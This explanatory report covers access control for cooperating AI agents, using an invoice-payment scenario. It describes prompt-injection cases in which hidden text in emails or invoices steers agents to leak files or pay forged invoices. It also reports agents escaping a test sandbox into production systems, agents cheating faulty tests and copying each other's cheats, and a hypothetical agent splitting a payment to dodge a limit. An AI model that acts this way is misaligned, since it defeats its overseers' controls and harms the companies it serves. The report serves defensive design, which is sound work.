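In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ask what a company needs if an attacker can control everything an agent's model writes. They derive eight requirements and rate how far each standard can meet them. Their ratings for the standards above follow. Biscuit's ratings match those of macaroons, except that Biscuit partially supports the record of actions.

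| Requirement | Token Exchange | RFC 8705 and 9449 | SPIFFE | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each step's authority to a person's grant | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Only ever narrow authority at a handover | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Tie credentials to their holder | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Replace keys automatically | No | No | Yes | No |
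| Withdraw authority promptly | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Keep a tamper-evident record of actions | Partly | No | No | No |
| Make access decisions outside the model | No | No | No | Yes |

Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement essential. It calls for an enforcement point, software outside the model that allows or blocks each request according to policy. If the model's output determines what the model may do, whoever controls that output also controls the model's permissions.

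The paper then examines LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three toolkits for building agents, along with MCP's authorization rules. The LangGraph test used a scripted agent to see whether forbidden tool calls went through. The other assessments relied on reading the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the MCP specification. By default, the three toolkits met none of the eight requirements. None of them claims to be an authorization system, so developers have to add these controls themselves. MCP met some requirements in part but had no rule for narrowing authority from agent to agent. The ratings involve judgment, and two of the paper's tables differ on MCP. One gives it partial credit for revocation and none for audit, while the other does the reverse.

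Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools, in about 160 lines of Python to show that the standards' functions can work together. At each handover, the broker issues a short-lived token that carries narrower permissions than the last and is tied to the receiving agent's identity. It checks every tool call against the token and logs the chain of handovers. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its own design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

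In the best-known test of the broker, an attacker took over a sub-agent in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions. When agents simply forwarded a broad token, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5 across 2,000 random scenarios.

Both numbers follow largely from the setup. The 8,100 is the size of the environment, because the forwarded token gave access to everything, and the 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks in the scenarios. A real company's reduction would depend on how broad its current grants are and how narrowly it can describe its tasks. The sub-agent's access matched the size of its task and would not grow as the company added systems, which is the more useful result and one that Dantuluri and Sundi also emphasize.

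The tests also don't show whether agents can still finish their tasks with such narrow grants, because Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to any of the toolkits or tried it with a live model. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code for others to check.

The broker's protection against theft depends on the agents' identities, since a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The paper lists the confused deputy among the attacks that the broker blocks, but this can only be true of actions outside the grant, because narrowing a grant doesn't prevent misuse of what it still allows.

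An agent may also bypass the enforcement point. AGNTCY describes an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in which agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. AGNTCY cites this as a reason to limit an agent's authority to its task. Narrower tokens might have made some of the systems harder to enter, but tokens don't restrain an agent that can break the software that checks them.

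### Storing delegation outside the token

Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, record delegations in a central graph, and services consult it at each request. The graph contains relations such as "Alice has delegated to the planning agent" and "this folder belongs to the web project". An agent may read a document only if three things are true at that moment:

1. Some person has permission to read the document.
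2. An unbroken chain of valid delegations leads from that person to the agent.
3. The agent has an active session in a scope, such as a project, that covers the document.

The paper calls this approach compositional because it adds these relations on top of a company's existing access rules without rewriting them. It proves that whenever the combined system allows an agent's request, all three conditions hold, and that people's own permissions stay the same. A delegation can also carry conditions, such as an expiry time or a limit on how many times agents may pass it on.

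In the main example, Alice delegates to a planning agent, which delegates document reading to a reading agent and could delegate code changes to a coding agent. A malicious document tells the reading agent to send the project's code to production. The reading agent has no delegation for this, so the graph denies the request. The defense is weaker if the reading agent's summary persuades the planning agent to pass the request to the coding agent. The planning agent is allowed to delegate code changes on Alice's behalf, so the coding agent would then have a valid delegation chain.

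Deleting a delegation from the graph takes effect at the next check, whereas a token may keep working until it expires. But every service must be able to reach the graph, and Ibrahim and Li assume a single trusted domain. A token can be sent with a request to another company. The two can be combined, since the graph can take in delegations from tokens.

Ibrahim and Li tested how fast checks ran with up to about 786,000 invented relations modeled on shared folders and chat channels. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds. In the largest tests, the average check took about 2.2 times as long with the agent relations as without them, because a minority of checks were much slower. These delays are small compared with the time a language model takes to respond. The broker's time of 2.6 millionths of a second isn't fairly comparable, because the broker checked one small token and didn't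 search a large graph.

The proof also guarantees less than attenuation does. It requires a chain to start with an authorized person, but does not require that person to have started the current request. Suppose the invoice company's finance director may pay suppliers and has delegated that power to the payments agent. Any request to that agent can then satisfy the conditions, including one that began with the employee or a forged email. T3 is tighter because it belongs to one task and one invoice. The proof does not establish that authority narrows along the chain either, since Ibrahim and Li leave the ordering of scopes to the policy's designer and a formal treatment of attenuation to future work.

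### What the protocols require

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July version, makes authorization optional. Servers that an agent reaches over the web should follow its OAuth-based rules if they use authorization, while programs on the same computer should take credentials from their environment. When a client requests a token, it must name the server it intends to use, as RFC 8707 specifies. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), a server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient and must not forward the token it received. If it needs another service, it uses a separate token from that service's authorization server.

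These rules forbid token forwarding between an agent and its tools, but they don't require the separate token to be narrower than the previous one. A tool server with broad permissions of its own can therefore still act as a confused deputy.

A client's grant can also grow. When a server refuses a request because a scope is missing, the client should ask for a new token that combines the scopes it requested before with those it now needs:

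S_new = S_old ∪ S_required.

This lets the client keep permissions it needs for other work. But a procurement agent that starts by reading purchase orders and later needs to change an invoice's status just once ends up with both scopes. The authorization server can refuse the increase, and a user may have to approve it, but the procedure doesn't remove the extra scope afterward, which can lead to permission drift.

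Many servers have more basic security problems. Dantuluri and Sundi report that in the measurement study that found so many static keys, more than 40% of the servers offered tools with no authentication. The same study tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

The A2A protocol leaves more decisions to the companies that use it. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, requires an agent to check authorization on every operation, such as viewing or canceling a task, but lets each agent define the rules. It also gives agents a way to request more authority. Suppose a $12,000 invoice exceeds every limit in the chain. The payments agent can put its task into a state called "authorization required", and the procurement and assistant agents can do the same with theirs until the request reaches a person who can decide.

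The protocol's current working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, leaves open what a yes from that person would permit, how long the permission would last and how someone would revoke it. Under the draft, agents must not treat the change of state as permission in itself, or assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task. Because the permission's scope and duration are undefined, one company's payments agent might treat the approval as valid for one payment, while another's treats it as valid for the day.

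Unlike MCP requests, which name the tool, A2A requests have no standard field that names the operation, so an enforcement point has no operation name to check against a policy. The receiving agent has to infer from the message's text whether the request is to pay an invoice or explain one. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation. The receiver would use the declaration only to narrow what the sender could already do, because otherwise a sender could claim authority by declaring it. No such extension is registered yet.

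The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, of OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Okta and other companies, describes how to combine SPIFFE-style identities, OAuth, token exchange and transaction tokens without a new protocol. Kasselman and colleagues also write that a user's click on "approve" in an agent's own window is not enough, and that the authorization server must turn the approval into a grant that services can verify. An IETF working group has adopted the draft, and in September 2026 a successor, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, replaced it, according to the original draft's IETF page. Other proposals already build on the draft, including *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), in which an Anthropic employee adapts it for platforms that run many agents for each customer.

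Specialists disagree about how much is missing from current standards. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by a contributor to the draft, argues that the necessary standards exist and that "we have an assembly gap". IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), an individual proposal, argues that no current standard lets a service verify that an agent started by another agent has not gained extra scope. Dantuluri and Sundi's ratings support a middle position, that the parts exist but no standard combination yet produces a token that is narrower, short-lived and tied to its holder at every handover. Until one does, two companies can each follow the standards and still be unable to check each other's delegation chains.

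### Who turns a task into a grant?

All of these methods need a first grant, T1, but the employee said only "handle this invoice". A person or a program has to convert that instruction into T1. If T1 allows payments of up to $10,000 to any supplier, attenuation starts from a grant that is already too broad. Kasselman and colleagues expect the conversion to happen in a planning step before the agent asks for access, but they declare the method out of scope. AGNTCY makes a related point, that a person approving a request can consider the task's purpose, but a service can't check a payment against a purpose written in ordinary prose.

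The IETF draft *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026) proposes that an agent examine a workflow with several steps, work out the smallest set of scopes that covers it, and request them together. This reduces the number of times a user has to give consent. But it also means the agent writes the request for the permissions that are supposed to restrain it, and models tend to request too much, as they did in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

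Other systems use a model to interpret the user's words and leave enforcement to conventional software. Ibrahim and Li describe Potti's Intent-Based Access Control, in which a model converts a prompt into permissions that an authorization engine then checks. Dantuluri and Sundi describe PAuth, which derives from the user's request a record of where each value in an action should come from. A bank's server could then check that an account number came from the supplier register and not from text in an email. This check would catch some misuse that stays within the granted permissions, which narrowing alone cannot do. It would not help if the register contained false details.

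The objection is weakest for routine work. A company that pays hundreds of invoices a month doesn't need a model to interpret each request. The finance department can write one grant template for the "supplier invoice" task and let ordinary software fill in the supplier from the register and the amount from the purchase order. The software can do this before any agent reads the contractor's email, so instructions hidden in the email can't affect the grant. Someone still has to maintain the template, and a person will need to approve invoices that don't fit it.

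The objection is stronger when the task is open-ended. If the employee instead asks the assistant agent to "find out why our cleaning costs have gone up", nobody can list in advance which contracts, messages and payment records will matter. The company might start by letting the agent read a limited set of records and require approval each time it needs access to more. It could withhold permission to make payments or change supplier details, since the question requires neither.

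## How can exchanges between agents be restricted and recorded?

Suppose the assistant agent messages the procurement agent, "Please process the attached $4,800 invoice from our cleaning contractor. It's urgent." A narrow token limits what this request can authorize. The company can also control whether the message arrives, what it may contain, and which later actions it can lead to.

### Registries and call lists

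Before the procurement agent acts, its software can check that the sender is in the company's registry of approved agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend refusing any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running. This keeps out an agent that an employee runs without approval, or an impostor that uses the assistant agent's name but lacks its key.

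What a registry listing tells you about an agent depends on how the agent was listed. In the A2A protocol, agents publish their own cards (*Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents*, 2025), so a card contains only what the agent's developer claims about it. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a managed directory that automatically lists agents built with two of the company's tools, according to *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025). Automatic listing makes the inventory more complete, but it doesn't mean that anyone has approved the agents. Shared registries are also attractive targets for attackers because, as *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out, one poisoned entry in a registry of plug-ins can affect every agent that consults it.

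A call list goes further by specifying which agent may make which requests to which other agent. Three agents can form six pairs of caller and receiver, but the invoice process needs only two of those pairs.

| Caller | Receiver | Operation | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agent | Procurement agent | Process an invoice | An employee has started an invoice task |
| Procurement agent | Payments agent | Pay an invoice | The invoice's status is "approved" |

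If an email contains a hidden instruction for the assistant agent to contact the payments agent directly, the request fails because that pair isn't on the list of permitted pairs. Such lists are starting to appear in products. In June 2026, Okta, which sells identity software, offered early access to a feature that lets customers set which agents may call a given agent, with what scope and for how long. Permissions can also differ by operation. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) has separate permissions for sending a message, delegating work and handing over control, so a company could let one agent ask another a question without letting it assign work.

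The receiving agent can add rules of its own. In *InterSAGE* (2026), the platform first verifies both agents' identities and finds the capabilities they have in common. The receiver's policy can then narrow these further, for example by accepting only agents from trusted developers:

S_session = S_policy ∩ (S_caller ∩ S_receiver).

Applying this rule literally to the invoice would block the payment, because the procurement agent has no capability to pay. To allow the payment, the agent's capability set would have to include authority that it can pass on but not use, as token T2 does.

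A call list can't filter out bad requests between two agents that are allowed to communicate. It also leaves open the route from the assistant agent through the procurement agent to the payments agent, because the company needs that route. A genuine delegation chain doesn't prove who is presenting it, so *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) treats inherited authority and the authentication of the current request as separate checks.

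### Gateways and message formats

The company can apply these rules at a gateway, a program that every message between agents passes through. The gateway looks up the call list and checks the token, then delivers or refuses the message and logs the result. Without a gateway, each agent's developers would have to build the same checks, and one careless team could let forbidden messages through.

But agents can communicate without sending messages. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* defines a communication channel as any resource that one actor can write to and another can later read. If the assistant agent saves a note in the contractor's folder and the procurement agent reads that folder, the note has the same effect as a message but bypasses the gateway. The company would therefore have to treat write access to the folder as permission to contact every agent that reads it.

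Free text is also hard for a gateway to check, so the company can instead require fixed fields for the operation, invoice number, supplier number, amount and purchase order. An agent would then have no field for claims such as "It's urgent" or "the finance director has already approved this." In *LLM-X* (2026), every message must fit a defined format, and the gateway validates it before delivery.

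Many message formats still allow free text. In the sample format in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the sender must choose one of eight message types, such as "request" or "inform", but can also fill in a natural-language content field that goes straight into the receiving agent's prompt. An attacker can put an instruction there, and the message will still pass validation. Removing the field helps, but validation would not catch a false amount in the correct format, and the procurement agent must still read the invoice, which could contain hidden text.

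Fixed fields also reduce how much private information agents share. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five older models on 1,000 tasks. Each task involved sensitive records but required only some of them. Unneeded sensitive information appeared in messages between agents in 68.8% of runs and in final answers in 27.2%. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then produced an appointment confirmation that contained no unneeded sensitive information. These leaks stayed inside the system, so the figures measure oversharing rather than theft. Newer models may overshare less.

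The researchers then masked fields that the receiving agent didn't need. In 120 scenarios, leakage inside the system fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task success also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly in tasks where the agents had a legitimate reason to share data.

### Departments, chain length and volume

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend putting high-risk agents in separate domains and strictly controlling handoffs. For example, a company could run its finance agents on a separate part of the network and accept only one operation from outside, "process an invoice". An attacker who took over a marketing agent then couldn't query suppliers' bank details, though a forged invoice could still get in through the same opening as a real one. Separation is harder to manage between companies. Agents within one company can share identities, policy terms and log formats, but *Authorization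 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that these shared assumptions fail across organizations.

Limits on chain length and call volume address runaway work. In a hypothetical case from the same agencies, a flaw makes agents keep replanning and handing off vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. Limiting chain length alone would not prevent this. If each agent can ask three others and a chain can have four handovers, a single request can still generate

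3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 calls.

Volume limits would slow a thief who wanted hundreds of payments, but they would not stop a single forged invoice. Separate limits for each agent may also fail to protect a shared budget. In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) found that service agents with individual payment limits together exceeded a shared cap in 47 of 60 runs. The company therefore also needs a limit on the total for each task.

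In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested several controls together on a six-agent system for analyzing financial documents, again with older models. They used 14 kinds of attack, with 50 variations of each. When the agents had only written instructions to protect them, 31.2% of attacks made an agent act outside its role. They then added signed messages, content checks at every agent's boundary, tool access restricted by role, and monitoring for unusual traffic. They report that this cut the rate to 4.2%, although their results for the individual attack categories average closer to 3%.

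Signing alone reduced attacks through messages between agents from 31% to 2.8%. The size of this drop is surprising, because a signature only shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it. An agent fooled by a poisoned document would still sign its next message. It is easier to see why restricting tools helps, because the gateway can refuse a tool call regardless of what the agent has read.

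### Two permitted actions that leak a file

Most of these controls check one message or action at a time, so they would miss a leak in which each step is permitted, as in the earlier personnel-file example. For example, hidden text in the invoice could tell the assistant agent to open a salary file and email it to the contractor. OpenAI recommends testing such combinations of capabilities as well as each capability alone.

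To block this leak, the enforcement point has to remember earlier actions. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, sets out a model in which each task opens a session, and software outside the language model keeps an authorization state for that session. The state contains the chain of agents, their remaining budgets, the task's declared purpose and the actions taken so far. It also contains a scope,

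S = (R, A, D, X),

where R is the set of permitted resources, A the permitted types of action, D the permitted classes of data, and X the pairs of action types that must not occur in the same session. When one agent passes work to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the limits of the second agent's role:

S1 ⊓ S2 = (R1 ∩ R2, A1 ∩ A2, D1 ∩ D2, X1 ∪ X2).

Permissions can only shrink, as they do with attenuated tokens, while prohibitions accumulate.

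Muruaga calls the ban on prohibited combinations "composition closure". Let X be the set of prohibited pairs of action types, and let H be the set of action types already used in the session. The gateway allows a new action of type a only if X contains no pair {h, a} with h in H. In the invoice case, if X contains {read confidential, send external}, the gateway blocks any external send that follows a confidential read in the same session.

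| Time | Action the assistant agent requests | Type | H before the request | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:01 | Open the contractor's invoice | Read ordinary | Empty | Allow |
| 11:02 | Open the salary file | Read confidential | Read ordinary | Allow |
| 11:03 | Email the contractor | Send external | Read ordinary, read confidential | Block |

At 11:01, the gateway would have allowed the same email. The record covers the whole session, so the block would also apply if the assistant agent gave the salary data to a second agent that tried to email it. The gateway doesn't have to recognize the data in the message, so rewording the data wouldn't help the attacker.

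The gateway would also block a harmless email confirming that the invoice had arrived. Pairs apply in either order, so an agent that has emailed the contractor can't open a confidential file later in the session. For attacks with more steps, Muruaga adds banned sequences, such as reading a confidential file, copying it elsewhere and then sending it internally.

The gateway checks composition closure along with the agent's identity, scope and budget. It also checks that the request belongs to the current session, that the action fits the declared purpose, and that the log is available. High-impact actions also need a single-use approval.

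Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if every such outcome requires at least one pair of actions in X, because the gateway would refuse whichever action came second. The proof assumes that X is complete and doesn't change during the session. It also assumes that the gateway checks actions one at a time, because otherwise two agents could perform both actions in a pair at the same moment. A task can be exempted from a pair at the start if its declared purpose requires both actions. An agent that sends confidential contracts to an outside lawyer would need this exemption, and the restriction on that pair would then no longer protect the task.

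### Monotonic blast radius

The second proof concerns blast radius, which here means the set of resources an agent could still affect. The company gives each resource r a score between 0 and 1, based on how many people or systems it touches, how hard damage would be to reverse, and how sensitive it is. Each agent has a ceiling, β_max, and has used up some amount, β_used. Its blast radius is

BR = {r ∈ R : blast(r) ≤ β_max − β_used}.

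Suppose an agent has a ceiling of 0.9 and has used 0.1, so it can affect resources that score up to 0.8. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, this includes a customer's personal record (0.72) but not a production database (0.88). At each handover, the suggested default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7, and the next agent inherits the amount already used. That agent has 0.63 − 0.1 = 0.53 left, so it can't affect the customer record.

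The blast radius can never grow from one agent to the next, because neither R nor the remaining budget can grow. It could stay the same if the company didn't lower the ceiling. The result also depends on sensible scores, which require judgment.

### How well did the model work?

Muruaga tested the model on public collections of attacks against agents, including InjecAgent and AgentDojo. The AgentDojo security test simulated an attacker in full control of the language model by inserting the harmful tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

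| Attack | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent: data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: data theft, with one pair missing from X | 100% | 39.9% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation of records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 100% rates for InjecAgent are a starting assumption, since the test assumes the harmful call is made and measures only whether the checks would block it. The direct-harm result shows that composition closure can't prevent damage from a single permitted action, because there is no combination to detect. In the invoice example, paying a forged $4,800 invoice is such an action, and the model doesn't check whether the amount or account number is right.

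Zero successful attacks is an encouraging result, but it depends on good rules. Muruaga wrote between three and nine prohibited pairs for each setting, knowing what kinds of attack to expect, and leaving out one pair let through nearly 40% of InjecAgent's data-theft attacks. An attack split across two sessions also succeeded, because each session starts with an empty record. The tests used no data from real deployments. On AgentDojo, a system called Progent with handwritten tool policies also stopped every attack and completed about as many tasks, so the tests don't show that a session record works better than carefully written rules for individual tools.

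The checks also interfered with legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, across 949 task-attack pairs, the task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person granting those approvals.

### A useful log entry

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend unified audit logs for all exchanges between agents. For the last step of the invoice task, an entry might contain:

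| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Supplier-invoice task 7315 |
| Original requester | Facilities employee 204 |
| Chain | Assistant agent → procurement agent → payments agent |
| Purpose | Pay cleaning invoice 8841 against purchase order 559 |
| Requested action | Pay $4,800 to the contractor's registered account |
| Policy decision | Allowed at 11:10 under payment policy 14 |
| Resulting change | Bank payment 60318 made; invoice status changed from "approved" to "paid" |
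| Integrity | Hash of the message; hash of the previous entry |

The recorded purpose should come from the task the employee started. An agent's own explanation is less reliable because the agent may have misunderstood the task or followed hidden instructions. Similarly, the recorded change should come from the bank's response, not from the agent's report that it paid.

Muruaga's system writes a log entry before each action and refuses the action if the log is unavailable. Every action it allows therefore has an entry, but that entry can't include the result, so the company needs to record the result in a second entry with the same identifier. An investigator who finds a decision without a matching result would then know that a payment may have failed halfway. The gateway should log refusals too, because the blocked email at 11:03 is probably the best evidence that something had manipulated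 the assistant agent.

A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data, and changing the data changes the code. Because each log entry includes the hash of the one before, altering or removing an entry in the middle leaves a hash that no longer matches the preceding entry. Someone could still delete the newest entries and leave a shorter log that looks intact. To detect this, the company can regularly store the latest hash somewhere else.

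### The privacy cost of keeping messages

The full text of a message could help explain why an agent acted, but keeping all of it creates a second copy of whatever the agents read. For the invoice, this might include the employee's mail and the contractor's bank details, which anyone investigating payment errors could then see. Logs that include the agents' reasoning can hold even more. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, El Yagoubi and colleagues found sensitive data in the logs in 85% of scenarios and in the data sent to tools in 74%. The model's reasoning sometimes included information that it then withheld from the tools. A log that names the original requester can also be used to monitor employees.

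OpenAI advises keeping the references and decision details needed to review actions, while minimizing private content. The company could put the fields above in the main log and store the message text separately, with fewer readers and an earlier deletion date. The message hash should use a secret key, since anyone could otherwise guess a short message, such as a salary, by hashing likely values until one matched. But if a fraud comes to light after the text has been deleted, the company will know which agents handled the payment but perhaps not what led the procurement agent to approve it.

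### Cheating that spreads between agents

Messages can also influence how agents behave, even when they grant no new authority. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so a correct solution would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or by stopping to report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

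When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of submitted work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to the agents being told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

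Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbors. Nothing in these networks was labeled "accepted". Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

Agents may have copied accepted cheats because they treated acceptance as permission, or because the cheats showed them a working method for a test they couldn't pass honestly. The second reason would help explain why they also copied rejected cheats.

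Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% versus 32%), but the gap nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule on their second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did.

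All the tasks were programming problems, so the rates may not carry over to office work. But the same thing could plausibly happen with invoices. Suppose several procurement agents share a record of past work, and one splits a $12,000 invoice into two $6,000 payments to stay under the $10,000 limit. If the record marks both as paid, other agents may copy the trick. Each message would still come from a registered agent, follow the call list and use the right fields. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the spread. Until someone studies this, it seems prudent to keep rejected work out of the records that agents read.

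### What central checks miss and cost

Some agents never use a gateway to communicate. A developer may build the procurement agent as three sub-agents that run in one program and exchange text through the computer's memory. The gateway sees only the program's calls to outside tools. It can still refuse a payment, but it can't tell which sub-agent requested it or why. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, studied a four-agent program in which a retrieved document contained a forged approval. They found that authorization outside the models could contain a compromised agent even after the models' own judgment had failed. For access purposes, the company should treat such a program as one agent holding all its sub-agents' permissions. If it needs to keep approval and payment apart, it should run the sub-agents that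 handle them as separate programs with separate credentials.

Filters that read message text are less reliable than checks on fields and permissions. El Yagoubi and colleagues classified 82% of the leaks they analyzed as rewordings, such as "account balance exceeds $50,000" in place of the exact figure. A filter that matches known patterns would miss these. Filters based on meaning can also miss leaks, and they sometimes flag harmless content. Paul and Nandy's filter flagged 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applied independently to each of the 15 messages in their sample workflow, about 30% of workflows would have at least one false alarm. That is tolerable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but not if it stops an invoice.

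Delay is a smaller problem. Paul and Nandy's checks added 225 milliseconds to a workflow that took 4.8 seconds. Muruaga's took less than a millisecond per action on a laptop, not counting network time. Waiting for a person's approval will usually take much longer.

A failed gateway, however, can stop all the work that depends on it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) calls for refusing actions when the authorization service is unavailable. Operators may choose to let actions through during development or migration, but they must log that choice. For payments, refusing is usually better because a late invoice costs less than a fraudulent transfer. The company can also run several copies of the gateway. With composition closure, all requests in a session should go through one copy, with a backup that has the same record, so that two copies don't approve the two halves of a forbidden pair at the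 same time.

An attacker who took over the gateway could approve any request and read every message, and Muruaga's proofs assume that this never happens. The bank's interface should therefore enforce the $10,000 limit itself, even on payments that the gateway has approved.

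## What would an access review of an autonomous agent examine?

A gateway can enforce the permissions a company has granted, but it can't determine whether an agent still needs them. Companies handle the same problem with employees through access reviews.

### How companies review employees' access

Companies review employees' access quarterly or annually, according to Security Today's *The Rise Of AI Agents Is Breaking Access Governance*. Typically, each manager gets a list of their staff's permissions and marks each one to keep or remove, and the IT department makes the changes. Microsoft's planning guide assigns the decisions to business units, which own the applications and know what access people need. A corporate governance team checks the records and rechecks past results for the most critical resources. Reviewers often see only the name of a permission, and perhaps how the person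 got it and when they last signed in.

Several sets of rules require access reviews. In SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for US federal systems, control AC-2 requires organizations to review accounts at an interval they choose. An addition to AC-6, the control on least privilege, requires them to check whether people still need their privileges and remove those they don't. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies to review user accounts at least every six months, and management must acknowledge that the remaining access is appropriate. Each company sets the interval for application and system accounts through its own risk analysis. An agent with its own identity looks more like one of these accounts than a user account.

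Financial audits are another reason to review access. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of public companies to assess financial reporting controls every year. The law doesn't prescribe access reviews, but auditors commonly ask for them as evidence that only the right people can change financial records. *Control 2.26*, an unofficial framework for financial firms, says companies have historically done these reviews only for identities that belong to people.

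Some rules use a time limit instead of judgment. STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Entra ID must automatically disable accounts after a 35-day period* (2025) reproduces a US defense rule that requires disabling accounts after 35 days of inactivity, because the owner of an idle account won't notice an intruder using it.

Reviewers have good reasons to approve all the permissions they review. A manager with 12 staff who each hold 40 permissions has 480 decisions to make, which leaves 15 seconds for each in a two-hour review. Reviewers also get complaints when they remove permissions, but rarely when they leave unneeded ones in place. Microsoft acknowledges in a training page that reviewers often lack both the records and the time to decide well. Okta introduced a step-by-step review screen in May 2026 to reduce "reviewer fatigue". Two months later, it added a setting that lets customers require a written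 reason for removing access but not for keeping it, which makes approval quicker than removal.

Both companies sell tools for this problem, and their statements don't measure how often reviewers make mistakes. An enterprise can measure this itself by planting a few permissions that a careful reviewer should reject and counting how many are approved.

### Why the same review fails for agents

An agent's job can change with one edit to its instructions. Employees' jobs change slowly, and there is usually some sign of the change. When a clerk moves to another team, for example, the clerk gets a new manager, and the move prompts someone to look at the clerk's access.

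An employee's manager sees their work, but the person responsible for an agent may never have watched it handle a task, particularly if they inherited it from a colleague. A reviewer who asks an employee what a permission is for will usually get a reliable answer. An agent asked the same question may give a plausible explanation for access it doesn't need.

Finally, reviewers can't tell everything an agent can do from a list of its permissions. Security Today describes a hypothetical hospital agent that summarizes patients' histories for clinicians. To write one summary, it combines clinical, laboratory and billing records that the hospital normally governs under separate rules. Every request is authorized, so a reviewer who checks each permission separately finds nothing wrong.

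### Confirming the owner and the purpose

Suppose the invoice company reviews its procurement agent in October, a year after launch. A reviewer from internal controls begins by finding the agent's owner.

Identity products divide this role differently. Microsoft calls the accountable businessperson the "sponsor" and the technical administrator who manages credentials and settings the "owner." Its Entra directory requires a sponsor when someone creates an agent identity, but an owner is optional. Separating the roles is sensible because the person who knows whether the work still matters often can't configure the agent.

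A filled-in sponsor field doesn't prove that anyone understands the agent. Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors per agent, including groups whose members all share the role. If a sponsor leaves the company, the role passes automatically to their manager, according to Microsoft's governance overview. This keeps agents from being left without a sponsor, but the manager may never have heard of the agent. So the reviewer should ask the owner to describe the agent's job before showing them its permissions.

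In the example, the project manager who launched the procurement agent left in August, and the head of accounts payable took it over. The new owner says the agent's purpose is to match invoices to orders and deliveries, request payment, and list unbilled deliveries at year end. The reviewer records this purpose and checks everything else against it.

### Direct permissions and effective reach

The procurement agent went live with six permissions. The company's directory now lists nine, and the reviewer finds two more that the directory doesn't show because engineers granted them directly inside the mail and finance systems, for a total of 11. In October 2026, Okta began offering early access to a feature that detects permissions created inside an application instead of through Okta's directory.

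The reviewer then follows the procurement agent's connections to other agents. The procurement agent can ask the payments agent to pay a supplier and the supplier agent to register a new one. It also saves a weekly report in a folder, and a reporting agent emails that folder's contents to suppliers. The call list contains only the first two connections, because the third runs through a shared folder. Through these three agents, the procurement agent can change the payments ledger, register suppliers and email outsiders, none of which its own permissions allow. It could also still get suppliers paid through the payments agent if it lost its own permission to create payments.

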